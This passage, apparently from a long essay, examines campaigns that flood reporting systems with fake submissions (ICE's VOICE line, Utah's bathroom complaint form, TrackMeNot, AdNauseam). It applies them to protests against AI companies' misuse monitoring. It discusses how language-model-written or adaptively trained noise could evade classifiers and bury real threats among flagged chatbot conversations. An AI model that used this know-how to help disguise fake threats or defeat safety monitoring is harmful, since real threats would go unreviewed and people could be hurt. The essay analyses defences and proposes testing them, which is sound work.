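Here v is the embedding of one log and r is the average embedding of the real reports. v · r is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in the two lists. |v| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in v, and |r| is the same for r. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. Damashek's similarity score for the NSA works much the same way but compares five-character strings instead of meanings.

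If an embedding had only two numbers and the average real report were (4, 3), a log at (3, 4) would have a distance of 1 − 24 ÷ 25, or 0.04, from that average, and a log at (−3, 4) would have a distance of 1.

The VOICE noise was considerably further from the average real report than a typical real report was, whereas well-disguised noise would have been about the same distance away. Laufer and Grupen also divided each set into anywhere from one to 100 clusters, and the noise clusters were always looser than the real ones. But the noise logs were almost as close to their own average as the real reports were to theirs, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. They think the callers had agreed on a set of pranks and described them in similar words.

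Logs of more than 150 words were also much more likely to be noise, whereas real reports greatly outnumbered noise among shorter logs. Laufer and Grupen suggest that pranksters talked for longer to waste the operators' time. However, the logs probably contain the operators' own descriptions, since a silent call has no words to write down, so the difference may partly reflect how much an operator chose to write about a strange call.

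Their finding that the noise was badly disguised also has a limitation. They separated the noise from the real reports by hand, so any prank that convinced them would have counted as a real report. They could show that the noise they recognised differed greatly from real reports, but not how much well-disguised noise the logs contained.

Joke calls were enough to block the VOICE phone line, because each one took up an operator's time or a place in the queue before anyone knew what it was about. Jokes may be weak obfuscation, however, when staff sort through written reports.

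Laufer and Grupen warn that future campaigns could use language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to write large numbers of reports that resemble real ones. These would fall into the same clusters as the real reports, so glancing at the topics would no longer be enough to remove them. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3, and anyone who wanted to protest against a chatbot company would already have access to one.

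### Harm to a tip line and harm from it

The same paper classifies the ways people can misuse a reporting line. Deceptive reports include false ones that damage the line or target another person, and exaggerated ones from people with a real problem who want faster help. Abnormal reports, such as opinions, trolling, threats against staff, profanity and accidental calls, take time to deal with even if they fool no one. Overloading relies on quantity, and ranges from silent calls to denial-of-service attacks, which send a system so much traffic that it stops working. The VOICE campaign combined trolling with overloading.

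Laufer and Grupen also list the harm that a reporting line can do when it works as intended. It can expose private information, let people threaten to report each other, and extend surveillance by the state and by neighbours. Hundreds of callers used VOICE to secretly accuse acquaintances, neighbours or relatives, often over petty grievances, according to Splinter's *This Is What It Looks Like*. ICE then left hundreds of the logs, still containing sensitive personal information, on its website for anyone to download. The "real" reports in the study were therefore sincere uses of the line, but not necessarily true or fair.

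### Two targets that went offline

In 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, the Dallas police asked the public to send videos through an app called iWatch Dallas. Fans of Korean pop music sent clips of their favourite performers dancing. Narcity reported that the police made their request at 12:48 a.m. on a Sunday and announced at 6:26 p.m. that the app was down because of "technical difficulties". It was still down the following afternoon, when HuffPost checked.

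Narcity blamed the fans, but HuffPost and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram considered the cause unclear, and the police told The Daily Dot that it was "still being determined". The timing makes the fans a likely cause. Videos are also much larger than text, so it might not have taken many to strain a small app. But there seems to be no published count of the uploads, and a rush of curious people downloading the app could also have strained it.

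In 2021, Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, set up a website to collect anonymous tips about abortions. A new state law allowed private citizens to sue anyone who performed or assisted in an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. Protesters sent the site invented stories, memes and prank photos. Some wrote software to help others do the same, and users of one program had shared more than 1,000 made-up stories by 3 September, according to NPR's *GoDaddy Is Booting A Site That Sought Anonymous Tips About Texas Abortions* (2021). Nobody outside the group knows the total, or how many of the tips were authentic.

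The group said it had expected trolls. It added a captcha, a short test meant to block automated submissions, according to another NPR report (2021). Salon (2021) wrote that the flood had crashed the site, but a spokeswoman for the group said the attempts to crash it had failed.

The site's web host, GoDaddy, then gave the group 24 hours to leave. GoDaddy said the site collected personal information about people without their consent, an objection that would have applied even if every tip had been sincere. The group moved its registration to Epik, a company known for accepting sites that others had rejected. Epik also objected to the form, and the group agreed to remove it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A website for ‘whistleblowers’ to expose Texas abortion providers was taken down*.

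The flood may still have contributed indirectly. After it failed to take the site down, a Gizmodo journalist suggested that activists target GoDaddy instead, TheBlaze reported. The fake tips had also drawn national attention to a form that GoDaddy might otherwise have overlooked for months.

Losing the form made little practical difference to the group. Abortion clinics were already complying with the law. *Activists protesting Texas abortion law focus their ire on this website* (Ortutay and Stengle, 2021) reported that the group's spokeswoman described the site as a symbol of the law and said that people could report violations in other ways. A colleague of hers was "thankful for the publicity".

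### A form that stayed open

The clearest example of an operator filtering out false reports and carrying on comes from Utah. A 2024 state law restricted which bathrooms and changing rooms transgender people could use in government buildings, and it required the state auditor to investigate complaints that public bodies were breaking it. The auditor, John Dougall, opened an online complaint form on 1 May. His office normally handled several hundred complaints a year. Dougall told KSL.com that the office received close to 10,000 about bathrooms within a week (*Auditor slams lawmakers over bathroom bill after receiving numerous 'frivolous' complaints*).

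Most of the false reports were easy to recognise. They included song lyrics and jokes, and came from people who called themselves "Joe Mama" or "Pearl McClutch". Staff deleted the overwhelming majority at the first screening, according to the Utah Office of the State Auditor's *State Auditor Releases Sample of Frivolous HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024). Some people also tried to bring down the form with spam, but failed.

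By 22 May the total had passed 12,000, so the pace had dropped from nearly 10,000 a week to about 1,000. Staff had picked out five complaints that might be sincere. Those five were technically outside the auditor's remit because they concerned individuals, but Dougall decided to investigate the government bodies involved, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Of 12K hoax trans bathroom complaints, Utah auditor investigates 5*.

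None of the five allegations held up, but the investigations revealed that the state's Department of Corrections had not adopted the privacy plan the law required. A sixth complaint led staff to discover that nobody had adopted one for bathrooms in the Capitol complex either, according to the Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Office of the State Auditor Completes Investigation of Two HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024). Only about one complaint in 2,000 was worth investigating, yet the office still found violations. It may also have deleted a few sincere complaints by mistake, but nobody can check this without the deleted files.

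The flood did take up the office's time. The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) reported that Dougall complained it took staff away from their regular work. Journalists then asked for copies of the complaints, which created more work. In a letter to a television station, Teerlink (2024), a member of Dougall's staff, estimated that reviewing and redacting them all would take "countless hours" and offered about 20 examples instead. She referred to "tens of thousands" of records, but the office published a figure of just over 10,000 that same day.

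Dougall had no enthusiasm for the job. "Indeed, no auditor sets out to become a bathroom monitor," he wrote in the Utah Office of the State Auditor's *State Auditor’s Statement on HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024). He accused the legislature of rushing the law through without consulting him, and told protesters to complain to legislators instead, because only the legislature could change it.

### Federal lines in 2025 and 2026

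In February 2025, the US Department of Education opened an "End DEI" portal for reports of discrimination in schools. The Trump administration wanted to abolish diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The form asked for an email address, the name of a school and a description of up to 450 words. Protesters filled it with film scripts and newsletters, according to The Advocate's *Trump and Moms for Liberty open snitch line for DEI in schools*. OutSFL's *Department Of Education Launches ‘End DEI’ Web Page* reported that an Instagram account with over two million followers encouraged false reports.

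The portal last worked on 13 May, less than three months after its launch. The shutdown apparently resulted from a lawsuit by a teachers' union, not from the protest. According to Alabama Daily News' *‘End DEI’ school complaint portal launched in February now offline* (2025), the department said that a federal court had ordered it not to enforce or implement the portal. The department doesn't appear to have published the number of submissions, so the size of the flood is unknown.

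ICE's general tip line, which is separate from VOICE, attracted similar protests and at least one false claim of success. In January 2025, a story spread that ICE had paused the line because so many people were reporting Elon Musk. *ICE Did NOT Announce It Was Pausing Hotline* (Schenk, 2025) traced the story to satire. When Schenk called, however, a recorded message said the line was not accepting reports and directed callers to a web form. A day later, PolitiFact (2025) heard a message about unusually high call volume but found no evidence that reports about Musk were the cause. When the White House advertised the number on X, people replied with demands for Musk's removal, according to Daily Dot's *New White House tip line to report immigrants bombarded with calls*, but those replies don't show how many people called.

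The tip line handles far more reports than VOICE or the Utah form did, which should make it harder to flood. ICE's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (December 2025) estimated that 515,358 people would use the online form, presumably in a year, or about 1,400 a day. Utah's 12,000 fake complaints would equal less than nine days of that traffic. The phone line is more vulnerable because it received only about 15,000 calls a month, according to Marcus in *Homeland Security urges Americans to report former lovers to ICE*, fewer than VOICE received on its worst day.

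ICE's analysts check tips from the public against government databases before they pass on a lead. These searches should expose many invented people and addresses, but they take time, whereas analysts can dismiss a joke about UFOs without a search. According to AILA's *DHS Announces Revamping of ICE Tip Line* (2025), the government promised the line more staff and resources in June 2025 after a firebombing in Colorado, not because of protesters.

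In 2026 the comedian Ben Palmer kept real reports away from ICE instead of sending it false ones. He set up a parody website that people mistook for an official ICE tip line, so their reports went to him, according to Raw Story's *DHS on the lookout for prankster who set up fake ICE tipline*. The Department of Homeland Security issued an alert about him to law enforcement.

### Why the outcomes differed

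| Target | Known volume | Duration | Operator's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOICE hotline, 2017 | 16,400 calls in a day, 9,400 the next | At least two days at high volume | Avoided publicity, tagged pranks | Over 98% of calls unanswered on the worst day, but the line survived |
| Dallas police app, 2020 | Unknown | Under a day before the outage | Announced technical difficulties | Offline until at least the next afternoon, cause unclear |
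| Texas abortion tip site, 2021 | Over 1,000 stories from one program | About a week | Added a captcha, changed web companies | Form removed over its collection of personal data |
| Utah bathroom form, 2024 | Over 12,000 complaints in three weeks | At least seven weeks | Deleted obvious fakes | Form stayed open, staff investigated six complaints |
| End DEI portal, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | None announced | Offline within three months, department cited a court order |
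| ICE tip line, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Sent callers to the web form | Line continued |

These floods were easy to start because anyone could take part for free in a few minutes, usually without giving a real name, and the operators had little chance of punishing participants. But this was true of nearly all the targets, so it can't explain why some coped much better than others.

A more important difference is that Utah's form stored every complaint until somebody could look at it, whereas VOICE operators had to answer calls as they came in and lost any caller who gave up. Sincere complaints to Utah stayed on file however many joke complaints followed. The Utah office also received fewer complaints in three weeks than VOICE received calls in a day.

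Having few staff was a serious weakness for VOICE but not for Utah, because Utah's staff could dismiss most complaints almost at a glance. At ten seconds each, the 12,000 complaints would take about 33 hours to review. If the protesters had written believable complaints that took five minutes each to review, the work would have taken 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year for one person.

Texas Right to Life's form broke the rules of the web companies it depended on, and those companies could withdraw their services. The companies had no stake in the form and good reason to avoid the controversy. The End DEI portal was vulnerable to a court ruling for similar reasons. In both cases, the people who got the form removed objected to its purpose or the information it collected, and didn't need to show that it was full of junk reports.

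All these campaigns found plenty of recruits because the tip lines had little public support, but operators didn't necessarily give up. Dougall openly disliked his task but carried on because the law required it. An organisation that ran a tip line by choice could have dropped it more easily. AI companies are between these cases. They have had no clear duty under US law to report violent users, but would face lawsuits and public anger if they stopped looking for them.

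Both sides also had reasons to misreport what happened. ICE denied a disruption that its own staff had described as overwhelming, while protesters celebrated the Dallas outage before anyone had established the cause. If a noise campaign hits an AI company, outsiders should be equally wary of the company's reassurances and the organisers' claims of success.

### How an AI service differs from a tip line

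An AI company is better protected against a flood than VOICE was, in two respects. First, most chatbot users, unlike people who contact a tip line, aren't asking for anyone's attention, and reviewers see their messages only if something flags them. Someone who called VOICE about a UFO took up an operator's time, but the same story typed into a chatbot would probably never reach a reviewer. Second, the flagged conversations are stored, as Utah's complaints were, so a flood wouldn't erase them.

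Accounts also let the company limit how much each user sends, slow down new registrations and ban people who join in, all within hours. ICE could not have banned everyone who rang VOICE about aliens unless it could also stop them from using another phone. However, chatbot protesters may be harder to spot than Utah's pranksters, who helped the staff by inventing silly names. A protester may use a long-standing account under a real name.

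Protest messages also arrive mixed with ordinary use, since the same person might type a fake threat and then ask for help with a tax return. ICE could have closed VOICE for a week and inconvenienced a small number of callers, but an AI company can't close its chatbot to stop a protest without cutting off all its customers. Even milder restrictions would affect people who had never heard of the campaign.

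Checking whether a report is real may also be harder for an AI company. An ICE analyst can look up a name in a database, and Utah's auditor could ask a school district for its privacy plan, but a reviewer at an AI company often has only the conversation and the account's history.

A real case that gets missed is also harder to catch later in AI monitoring than on a public tip line. A crime victim who couldn't get through to VOICE could call again the following week, and someone with a complaint about a public building could write to the legislature. A person using a chatbot to plan an attack wants to avoid notice, so he won't come forward if reviewers miss the first flag.

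## Experiments on telling generated noise from real activity

Reviewers would have a much easier job if software could separate protest messages from everything else before anyone read them. Researchers have tested this kind of sorting on web searches and ad clicks, where they knew which activity was fake because they had generated it. Simple classifiers removed almost all the fake searches, but in one small test Google's filters let most of the fake clicks through.

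### TrackMeNot's searches and its users' own

TrackMeNot, the browser extension that sends fake searches, begins with a list of queries taken from news feeds and popular searches. It sends them in random order and gradually replaces them with words from the results of the user's real searches, so the fake queries become closer to the user's interests. It also clicks on some of the results and can send several related queries in quick succession, as people often do.

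Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested whether a search company could tell TrackMeNot's generated searches from a user's real ones. It was impractical to ask privacy-minded volunteers for all their searches, so they used logs that AOL had published in 2006, with 21 million queries from 650,000 people over three months. They picked 60 people with varied habits and replayed each person's last month of searches on a separate computer while TrackMeNot ran alongside. The first two months served as the history a search company would already have.

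For each person, they trained standard classifiers on that history, labelled as real, and on 42,334 queries from a separate copy of TrackMeNot, labelled as fake. The classifiers used only the words in each query. On average, they classified 48.88% of the real searches and 0.02% of the fake ones as real.

Both figures slightly overstate the classifiers' accuracy. The 48.88% uses the best result from three classifiers, and a search company would not have known in advance which one to trust. The results for separate groups of users also imply that the error rate on fake searches was as high as 0.08%, which is still tiny.

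Results for individual users varied widely around the average. The classifiers recognised every real search by some users and fewer than 10% by others. They did worst on users who had searched ten times or fewer, recognising about 12% of their searches, compared with 34% for users who had searched more than 100 times. An AI company would have the same difficulty with new accounts.

When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on a different person's search history, the classifiers recognised none of the real searches by the three users tested. But examples from one copy of TrackMeNot were enough to identify noise from all the others. Identifying the noise would probably be harder in practice, because every copy in the experiment started with the same default news feeds and ran at around the same time.

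Sending more noise didn't seem to hide more of the user's real searches, but it did increase the number of fake queries mistaken for real ones. For one simulated person, the most consistent classifier recognised 56.25% of the real searches whether TrackMeNot sent ten queries a minute or a few an hour. At ten a minute, TrackMeNot would send 432,000 queries in 30 days. The classifier mistook 0.06% of fake queries for real at that rate, which would be about 260 over the month. Most people in the AOL logs searched fewer than 100 times in three months. If someone searched 30 times in the month, the classifier would label about 17 real queries and 260 fake ones as real. Peddinti and Saxena argue that a query labelled as real is very likely to be real, but this would not be true for such a user.

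### Losing half the real cases

Suppose the AI company in the earlier example had a filter with the same error rates. On the day of the protest, the company's detector flags 300,000 protest messages and 90 real cases. The filter would let through only 60 of the protest messages, so managers who judged it by how much noise it removed would think it was nearly perfect, but it would also discard 46 of the real cases. The reviewers would find the other 44, compared with 6 without a filter and 86 with the excellent triage described earlier.

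A less strict filter would probably save some of the real cases, but the experiment doesn't show how many. Peddinti and Saxena used the default settings, while the company in the example could let about 3.3% of the protest messages through before its reviewers ran out of time, 165 times the share of fake searches that got past the classifiers.

The comparison also has a more basic problem. The search experiment counted a query as real if the person had typed it, and its classifiers recognised such queries by their resemblance to earlier ones. Someone planning violence for the first time may write things unlike anything else in their account, so a filter trained on their history might accept their tax questions as genuine and discard a threat as noise. An account's history can help reviewers recognise a protester, but a sudden change in what the user writes may also mean that they have recently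 had a personal crisis.

The other half of the method is more useful for misuse monitoring. If protesters shared a program that generated messages, the company could run the program to collect as many examples as it needed. It would have to repeat this whenever the program changed, and it couldn't collect examples of handwritten messages this way.

Later work on search found similar weaknesses. SimAttack, which compares each query with a profile of the user's past searches, identified up to 45.3% of the real queries that TrackMeNot was meant to hide. *OB-PWS* analysed six tools that hide searches among fake ones and found weaknesses in their designs.

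Houssiau (2023), in *Web Privacy*, points out that once somebody breaks one of these schemes, all the queries it disguised in the past become vulnerable too. An AI company that had stored its flagged conversations could likewise use a better classifier to sort them again after a protest. That would help it clear a backlog and correct its training data, but might come too late to prevent an attack.

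### Grouping searches by meaning

A company could also sort messages without labelled examples by grouping similar ones. Peddinti and Saxena tried this with standard software, which put the real and fake searches in the same group for every user.

Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, had more success by comparing the meanings of the words in the queries. They reasoned that people often search for the same subject several times, whereas TrackMeNot jumps between subjects because it picks queries at random. Three people used the extension for at least three days each. The researchers' software estimated how closely the queries were related, mostly with statistics from Wikipedia, and grouped them accordingly. It labelled the largest group as real and everything else as fake.

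| Queries in the set | Share of the largest group that was real | Share of all real queries found |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 100% | 15% |
| 131 | 100% | 25% |
| 305 | 87% | 19% |
| 600 | 13% | 7% |

The method was accurate for short periods but found only a small part of the real activity. Over longer periods, TrackMeNot sent enough queries for some of them to form separate groups, and the largest group was then mostly noise. With only four sets of queries, the exact percentages mean little, but the explanation for the decline in accuracy is convincing.

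In a protest against misuse monitoring, the largest groups would more likely be noise, because protesters may all be following the same suggestion, while people who are really planning violence mostly don't know each other and have different grievances. Grouping worked on the badly disguised pranks on the VOICE hotline, but a group of carefully disguised fake threats might also contain a real one.

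### AdNauseam's clicks

Nissenbaum and Daniel Howe, who also helped to create TrackMeNot, developed the browser extension AdNauseam with the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv. It hides advertisements from the user and clicks on them in the background. Howe and Nissenbaum explain in *Engineering Privacy and Protest* that the clicks are meant to spoil the profiles that advertising companies build of people's interests. The clicks may also cost advertisers money, because advertisers generally pay for each one. AdNauseam is closer to a noise campaign than TrackMeNot is, because it aims to damage the whole system as well as protect the user.

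Howe and Nissenbaum had to compromise between protecting users and producing convincing noise. AdNauseam requests the page behind an advertisement but does not run any code it receives, in case the code is malicious. An advertising network that counts a click only after its code has run would never register the visit.

The developers also had to decide how many advertisements the extension should click on. Clicking on all of them makes a visible protest, but the company can easily detect this and discard all of the user's clicks. A lower rate is harder to detect and more likely to distort the company's data. Howe and Nissenbaum let users set the share of advertisements clicked anywhere from zero to 100%.

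An advertising company loses little by ignoring one person's clicks, but a misuse monitor that ignored everything suspected protesters wrote would miss any participant who was planning real harm.

Howe and Nissenbaum measured how AdNauseam affected browsing speed, memory use and the number of outside companies a browser contacted. They left for future work the questions of whether advertising networks registered the fake clicks and whether the clicks changed anyone's profile.

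In 2021, Nissenbaum and Lee McGuigan, a media scholar, addressed the first of these questions in an experiment, which McGuigan described in MIT Technology Review. They used a test website that carried Google advertisements, with one account that paid for clicks and another that received a share of the money. Google charged for AdNauseam's clicks in browsers operated by people and in three of the four operated by software. The website's account earned $100.

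InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google’s Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy* quotes McGuigan's conclusion that Google's defences "were not sensitive to the sort of clicking behavior typical of AdNauseam use". The technology site Input reported that Google had failed to filter out most of the clicks. A Google spokeswoman replied that the company caught "the vast majority of this automated fake activity" and that a small experiment was not representative.

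McGuigan and the spokeswoman could both be right. Much fake clicking is done for money, and a filter could catch most of it by looking for suspicious addresses or a website with far too many clicks. AdNauseam's clicks come from ordinary people's browsers, mixed with their other online activity. Protest messages from long-standing chatbot accounts would have the same advantage. In addition, Peddinti and Saxena trained their classifiers specifically to recognise TrackMeNot, while a general filter has to deal with many kinds of fake activity at once.

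An older test produced a similar result. In 2015, researchers used software to view YouTube advertisements 150 times, and Google charged them for 91 of the views, according to Business Insider's *A new study indicates that Google charges advertisers for YouTube ads*. YouTube's public view counter had already rejected some of the views that Google's advertising system billed. Google apparently had enough information to recognise those views as fake, but its billing system either lacked that information or applied a more lenient standard.

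Google says it filters most invalid clicks immediately but may need several weeks to recognise some suspicious patterns. It credits advertisers for invalid clicks that it detects after charging for them, "where appropriate and possible", according to Sharma (2026), in *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads*. The tool shows advertisers how much filtering has saved them and how much Google has credited to them. With more time, Google might have rejected some of the clicks it accepted in 2021, and it has had five years since then to improve its filters.

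Advertising platforms can tolerate delayed detection because they can refund advertisers. An AI company could similarly restore a harmless protester's account weeks after banning it, but it has no equivalent remedy when its reviewers reach a real threat too late.

The 2021 test showed that Google's billing system accepted the clicks, but not that the clicks made Google's profiles of the users' interests inaccurate. Similarly, a protest message that triggers a flag doesn't necessarily make real cases harder for reviewers to find.

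### Removing the tool

Google had already used another defence against AdNauseam in January 2017, when it removed the extension from the Chrome store, which had distributed most of the 50,000 or so copies. It also stopped people from installing or updating AdNauseam by hand, and users lost access to their saved data, according to Howe and Nissenbaum.

Google said it removed the extension because an extension must have a single, clear purpose. It later added that one extension shouldn't both block and hide ads. Howe and Nissenbaum found this hard to believe, because other popular ad blockers did both and remained in the store. Google denied that the automatic clicking was the reason. The removal cut off the easiest way for new users to join.

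AdNauseam still worked well enough to be tested four years after the ban. Most AI companies would find such a ban harder to impose, because they don't run the store where protesters would get an extension. Google is an exception, since it runs the Chrome store and also makes Gemini. But even Google couldn't use a store ban to stop a protest in which people typed their own messages into the chatbot, because they wouldn't need an extension.

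Removing a protest tool can also look like censorship, especially if the company gives a reason its critics don't believe. A company that wants the public to accept its monitoring would do better to say openly that it objects to the automated messages.

### Noise that adapts to its target

TrackMeNot chooses its fake searches largely at random, without measuring whether they have any effect. Harpo, a tool that researchers presented in 2022, instead uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to decide when to add a fake page visit to a person's browsing and which page to use. It gets a reward when the fake visits distort the profile that a simulated tracking company builds.

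De-Harpo applies a similar idea to YouTube. It adds fake videos to a person's viewing history, which makes YouTube's recommendations less useful both to a company that wants to profile the viewer and to the viewer. De-Harpo therefore uses a second model, on the viewer's side, to estimate what YouTube would have recommended without the fake videos.

This kind of noise should be harder to filter than random noise, because the tool can learn to avoid choices that look out of place. But the tool needs a way to measure its success. Harpo can train against models of tracking companies, and people can see which advertisements and videos they get. Chatbot users get hardly any feedback of this kind. Protesters could train a tool against their own classifier, but what worked against it might not work against the company's.

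### Mistaking other people for protesters

A detector for identifying protesters also has a false positive rate, and the harm from its mistakes depends on where the company uses it.

If OpenAI searched all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users for participants in a protest, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 8 million people. Even if it also found all 100,000 participants in a protest like the one in the example, only about one in 81 of those flagged would be protesters, so banning everyone flagged would mostly ban people who had not taken part.

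The same detector would be much more useful if the company applied it only to flagged conversations. On the day of the protest, about 10,000 flagged conversations come from people outside the protest, and 90 of those are real cases. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would wrongly set aside about 100 of the 10,000, including on average about one real case. On a day without a protest, it would still set aside about 100 conversations, but there would be no flood of noise to justify the risk of missing a real case.

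These figures assume that the detector makes the same share of mistakes on real cases as on ordinary false alarms, which is probably not true when the noise is disguised. A protest message that imitates a threat looks much more like a real threat than like a question about weedkiller. The detector could discard half of the 90 real cases and still have an overall false positive rate of less than 0.5%, if it made hardly any mistakes on the ordinary false alarms.

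A company should therefore measure the errors on real cases separately, which is difficult when there are so few of them. If its detector kept all 20 confirmed threats in a test, the true loss rate could still be 10%, since a detector that loses one case in ten has about a 12% chance of keeping all 20.

### Noise written by language models

TrackMeNot's noise consists of short queries generated by an ordinary program, and AdNauseam's noise contains no text. Tests of these tools are therefore weak evidence of how well a company could recognise protest messages written by a modern language model.

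Noise generated by a language model would lack some of the weaknesses that made TrackMeNot detectable, because a model can keep to one subject over a long conversation and doesn't need a list of words from news feeds. Al-Rfou and colleagues expected their own method to be less effective against fake searches that were even more closely related. Laufer and Grupen's warning about fake reports to tip lines applies here too.

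People who gave the same model similar instructions could get messages with similar plots or turns of phrase, even if no two were identical. The company could learn to recognise these patterns by generating its own examples, as Peddinti and Saxena did with TrackMeNot. This would work less well if participants used several models or rewrote the messages themselves.

A reviewer needs to know whether the user means what a message says, and the fact that a machine wrote it is only weak evidence of that. Many people paste AI-written emails, essays and stories into chatbots for ordinary reasons, so a filter for machine-written text would catch many harmless users. A person planning an attack could also use a language model to write a message.

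A chatbot conversation gives the company more evidence than a search query. A user with a real plan may return to the plan, react to the answers and mention details that fit the account's other activity. Anthropic's self-assessment method could detect these signs. But a protester's language model could also sustain a conversation, and the published accuracy of self-assessment doesn't show how well it would work on deliberate fakes.

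### The experiment that is missing

The tests of search and advertising tools examined whether a company could still build an accurate profile of a person, or whether it would accept a fake click. None of them involved a team with limited time to read a queue of alarming messages that included a handful of real threats.

An AI company could run a more relevant experiment without waiting for a protest. It could take a sample of old flagged conversations, including some confirmed threats, and add fake ones written by volunteers trying to imitate sincere users. Reviewers would work through the mixture at their normal speed, without knowing which conversations were fake. The company could vary the amount of noise and how well the volunteers disguised it, and measure how many real threats its software discarded, how many its reviewers never reached, and how many they opened but failed to recognise.

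## Who takes part, what it costs them and when it can be justified

Even a well-disguised campaign needs people to send the messages. TrackMeNot, the extension that sends fake searches, is one of the few obfuscation tools with a published download count. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) reported over 350,000 downloads since August 2006, and the count had reached 390,909 when Peddinti and Saxena studied the extension in 2010. About two billion people used the internet that year, so at most one in 5,000 of them used TrackMeNot. The share was probably lower, because some people will have downloaded it twice or soon removed it.

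Such a small share might be enough against a large AI company. One in 5,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users would be 160,000 people, more than the 100,000 protesters in the flooding example. But TrackMeNot took about four years to collect its downloads, whereas a flood needs everyone within a few days. People in a noise campaign would also be asked to send suspicious-looking messages on purpose, while TrackMeNot ran by itself and was meant to be harmless to its users. Even so, critics worried that it might invent searches about bombings or drug use and get people into trouble. Its developers replied that users could control this by choosing the news feeds it drew on.

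### From interest to action

In surveys, far more people report protesting against technology companies in other ways. *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 398 American web users about Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. 30% said they had stopped or changed their use of at least one company's products because they disapproved of its values or actions. Another 19% were interested in doing so but weren't protesting against any of the five. Those who were interested often gave the lack of an alternative product as a reason for holding back.

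Most of the protest consisted of leaving or blocking. Respondents reported 93 instances of giving up a company's products entirely, 41 of using ad blockers and 27 of using fake accounts or false data, the tactic closest to noise. An instance is one person using one tactic against one company, so at most 27 people, or 7% of the sample, had tried anything like noise. Some of them may only have wanted to keep their own details private.

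A field test shows that commitment can fade even among activists. In *Out of Site*, Li, Alarcon and colleagues (2018) gave 42 members of two existing boycott campaigns a browser extension that hid or marked the targeted companies' products and search results. After an 18-day trial, 26 of them kept it. Some participants made an exception for Amazon or found ways to reach websites they had agreed to avoid. The extension automated most of the boycott, and nobody risked arrest by using it.

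The same researchers explain why online protests have trouble getting started. People are more likely to persist if they can see the group making progress, but at the beginning they are put off by how few others have joined. Some also leave the effort to others. Organisers of a noise campaign would have hardly any progress to show, since outsiders can't see the flags.

*Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on how the public can use its data to pressure technology companies, is more optimistic about recruitment. It argues that a data strike can spread through a simple call to join, without central leadership, and that organisers can increase its effect by recruiting heavy users. In a noise campaign, however, a chatbot's heaviest users would have the most to lose from a ban.

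### Avoiding the subject

Most people seem to become more careful about what they read and write when they learn that someone may be watching. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney examined 32 months of traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects, from before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures of June 2013. He chose the articles using a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism-related keywords. Average monthly views fell by 526,614, or about 19.5%, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) gives a drop of nearly 30%, probably because it refers to the immediate fall rather than the difference between the two averages.

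Views of articles about US security forces, a presumably safer subject, fell much less, according to *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. A general decline in Wikipedia reading is therefore a less likely explanation. Other events could still have contributed, since Penney couldn't observe the same months without the Snowden revelations.

Research on Google searches, such as Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's, found a similar reaction. According to the news report on Penney's study, searches for sensitive terms fell 5% immediately after the disclosures, and surveys found a sharp increase in the use of privacy tools, which hide people's activity instead of adding noise to it.

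The protest extensions ScareMail and Flagger appeared in the same year, and Flagger attracted only 2,000 users. A loss of half a million page views a month suggests that avoidance was far more common than noise, although one person can account for many views.

If chatbot users reacted in the same way, an AI company would see fewer alarming conversations after a controversy over monitoring. That would reduce the reviewers' work but could make detection worse. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) raises the concern that users will censor themselves and that people who need help will hide the signs of it.

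### What a participant risks

The most likely penalty is a ban, which may be trivial for someone with a free account but serious for someone who keeps years of work in a paid one. Even without a ban, a flagged protest message could later make a harmless new one look like part of a pattern.

A visit from the police is much less likely but much worse. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Florida case in which Anthropic reported a user. On 26 September the woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she said she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home. She faces a second-degree felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison.

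The woman said she used AI like a "diary". Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets someone else view them, so her lawyers might argue that she expected no human reader. A participant in a noise campaign could hardly argue this, because participants send their messages to make reviewers read them.

In 2025 a 13-year-old in DeLand, Florida, used a school laptop to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. He told the police he was "just joking", but they arrested him, according to Euronews' *Florida teenager arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill his friend* (2025). The alert came from Gaggle, the school's monitoring software, not from OpenAI. A pupil who joined a noise campaign on a school device could therefore be reported to the campus police officer even if OpenAI's reviewers never saw the messages.

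Other Florida arrests that year involved messages between people. A 15-year-old who wrote on Snapchat and in a group chat that everyone at her school was "getting shot" told detectives she had been joking, according to Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *East Lake High School Student Arrested for Written Threats* (2025). In Volusia County, which includes DeLand, deputies arrested four children aged 11 to 15 over school threats within days, according to a local report in AI Incident Database's *Four kids in Volusia County accused of making school threats* (2025). Deputies there also arrested a 17-year-old who had allegedly said he was bringing an AK-47 to school. They confirmed that he had no access to a firearm, but the written threat is itself a felony in Florida, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *2 Taylor High School students arrested for threats to kill*.

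An arrest can do serious harm even if the authorities eventually accept that nobody was in danger. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose joke about killing Mexicans set off Gaggle. Her family says the authorities interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

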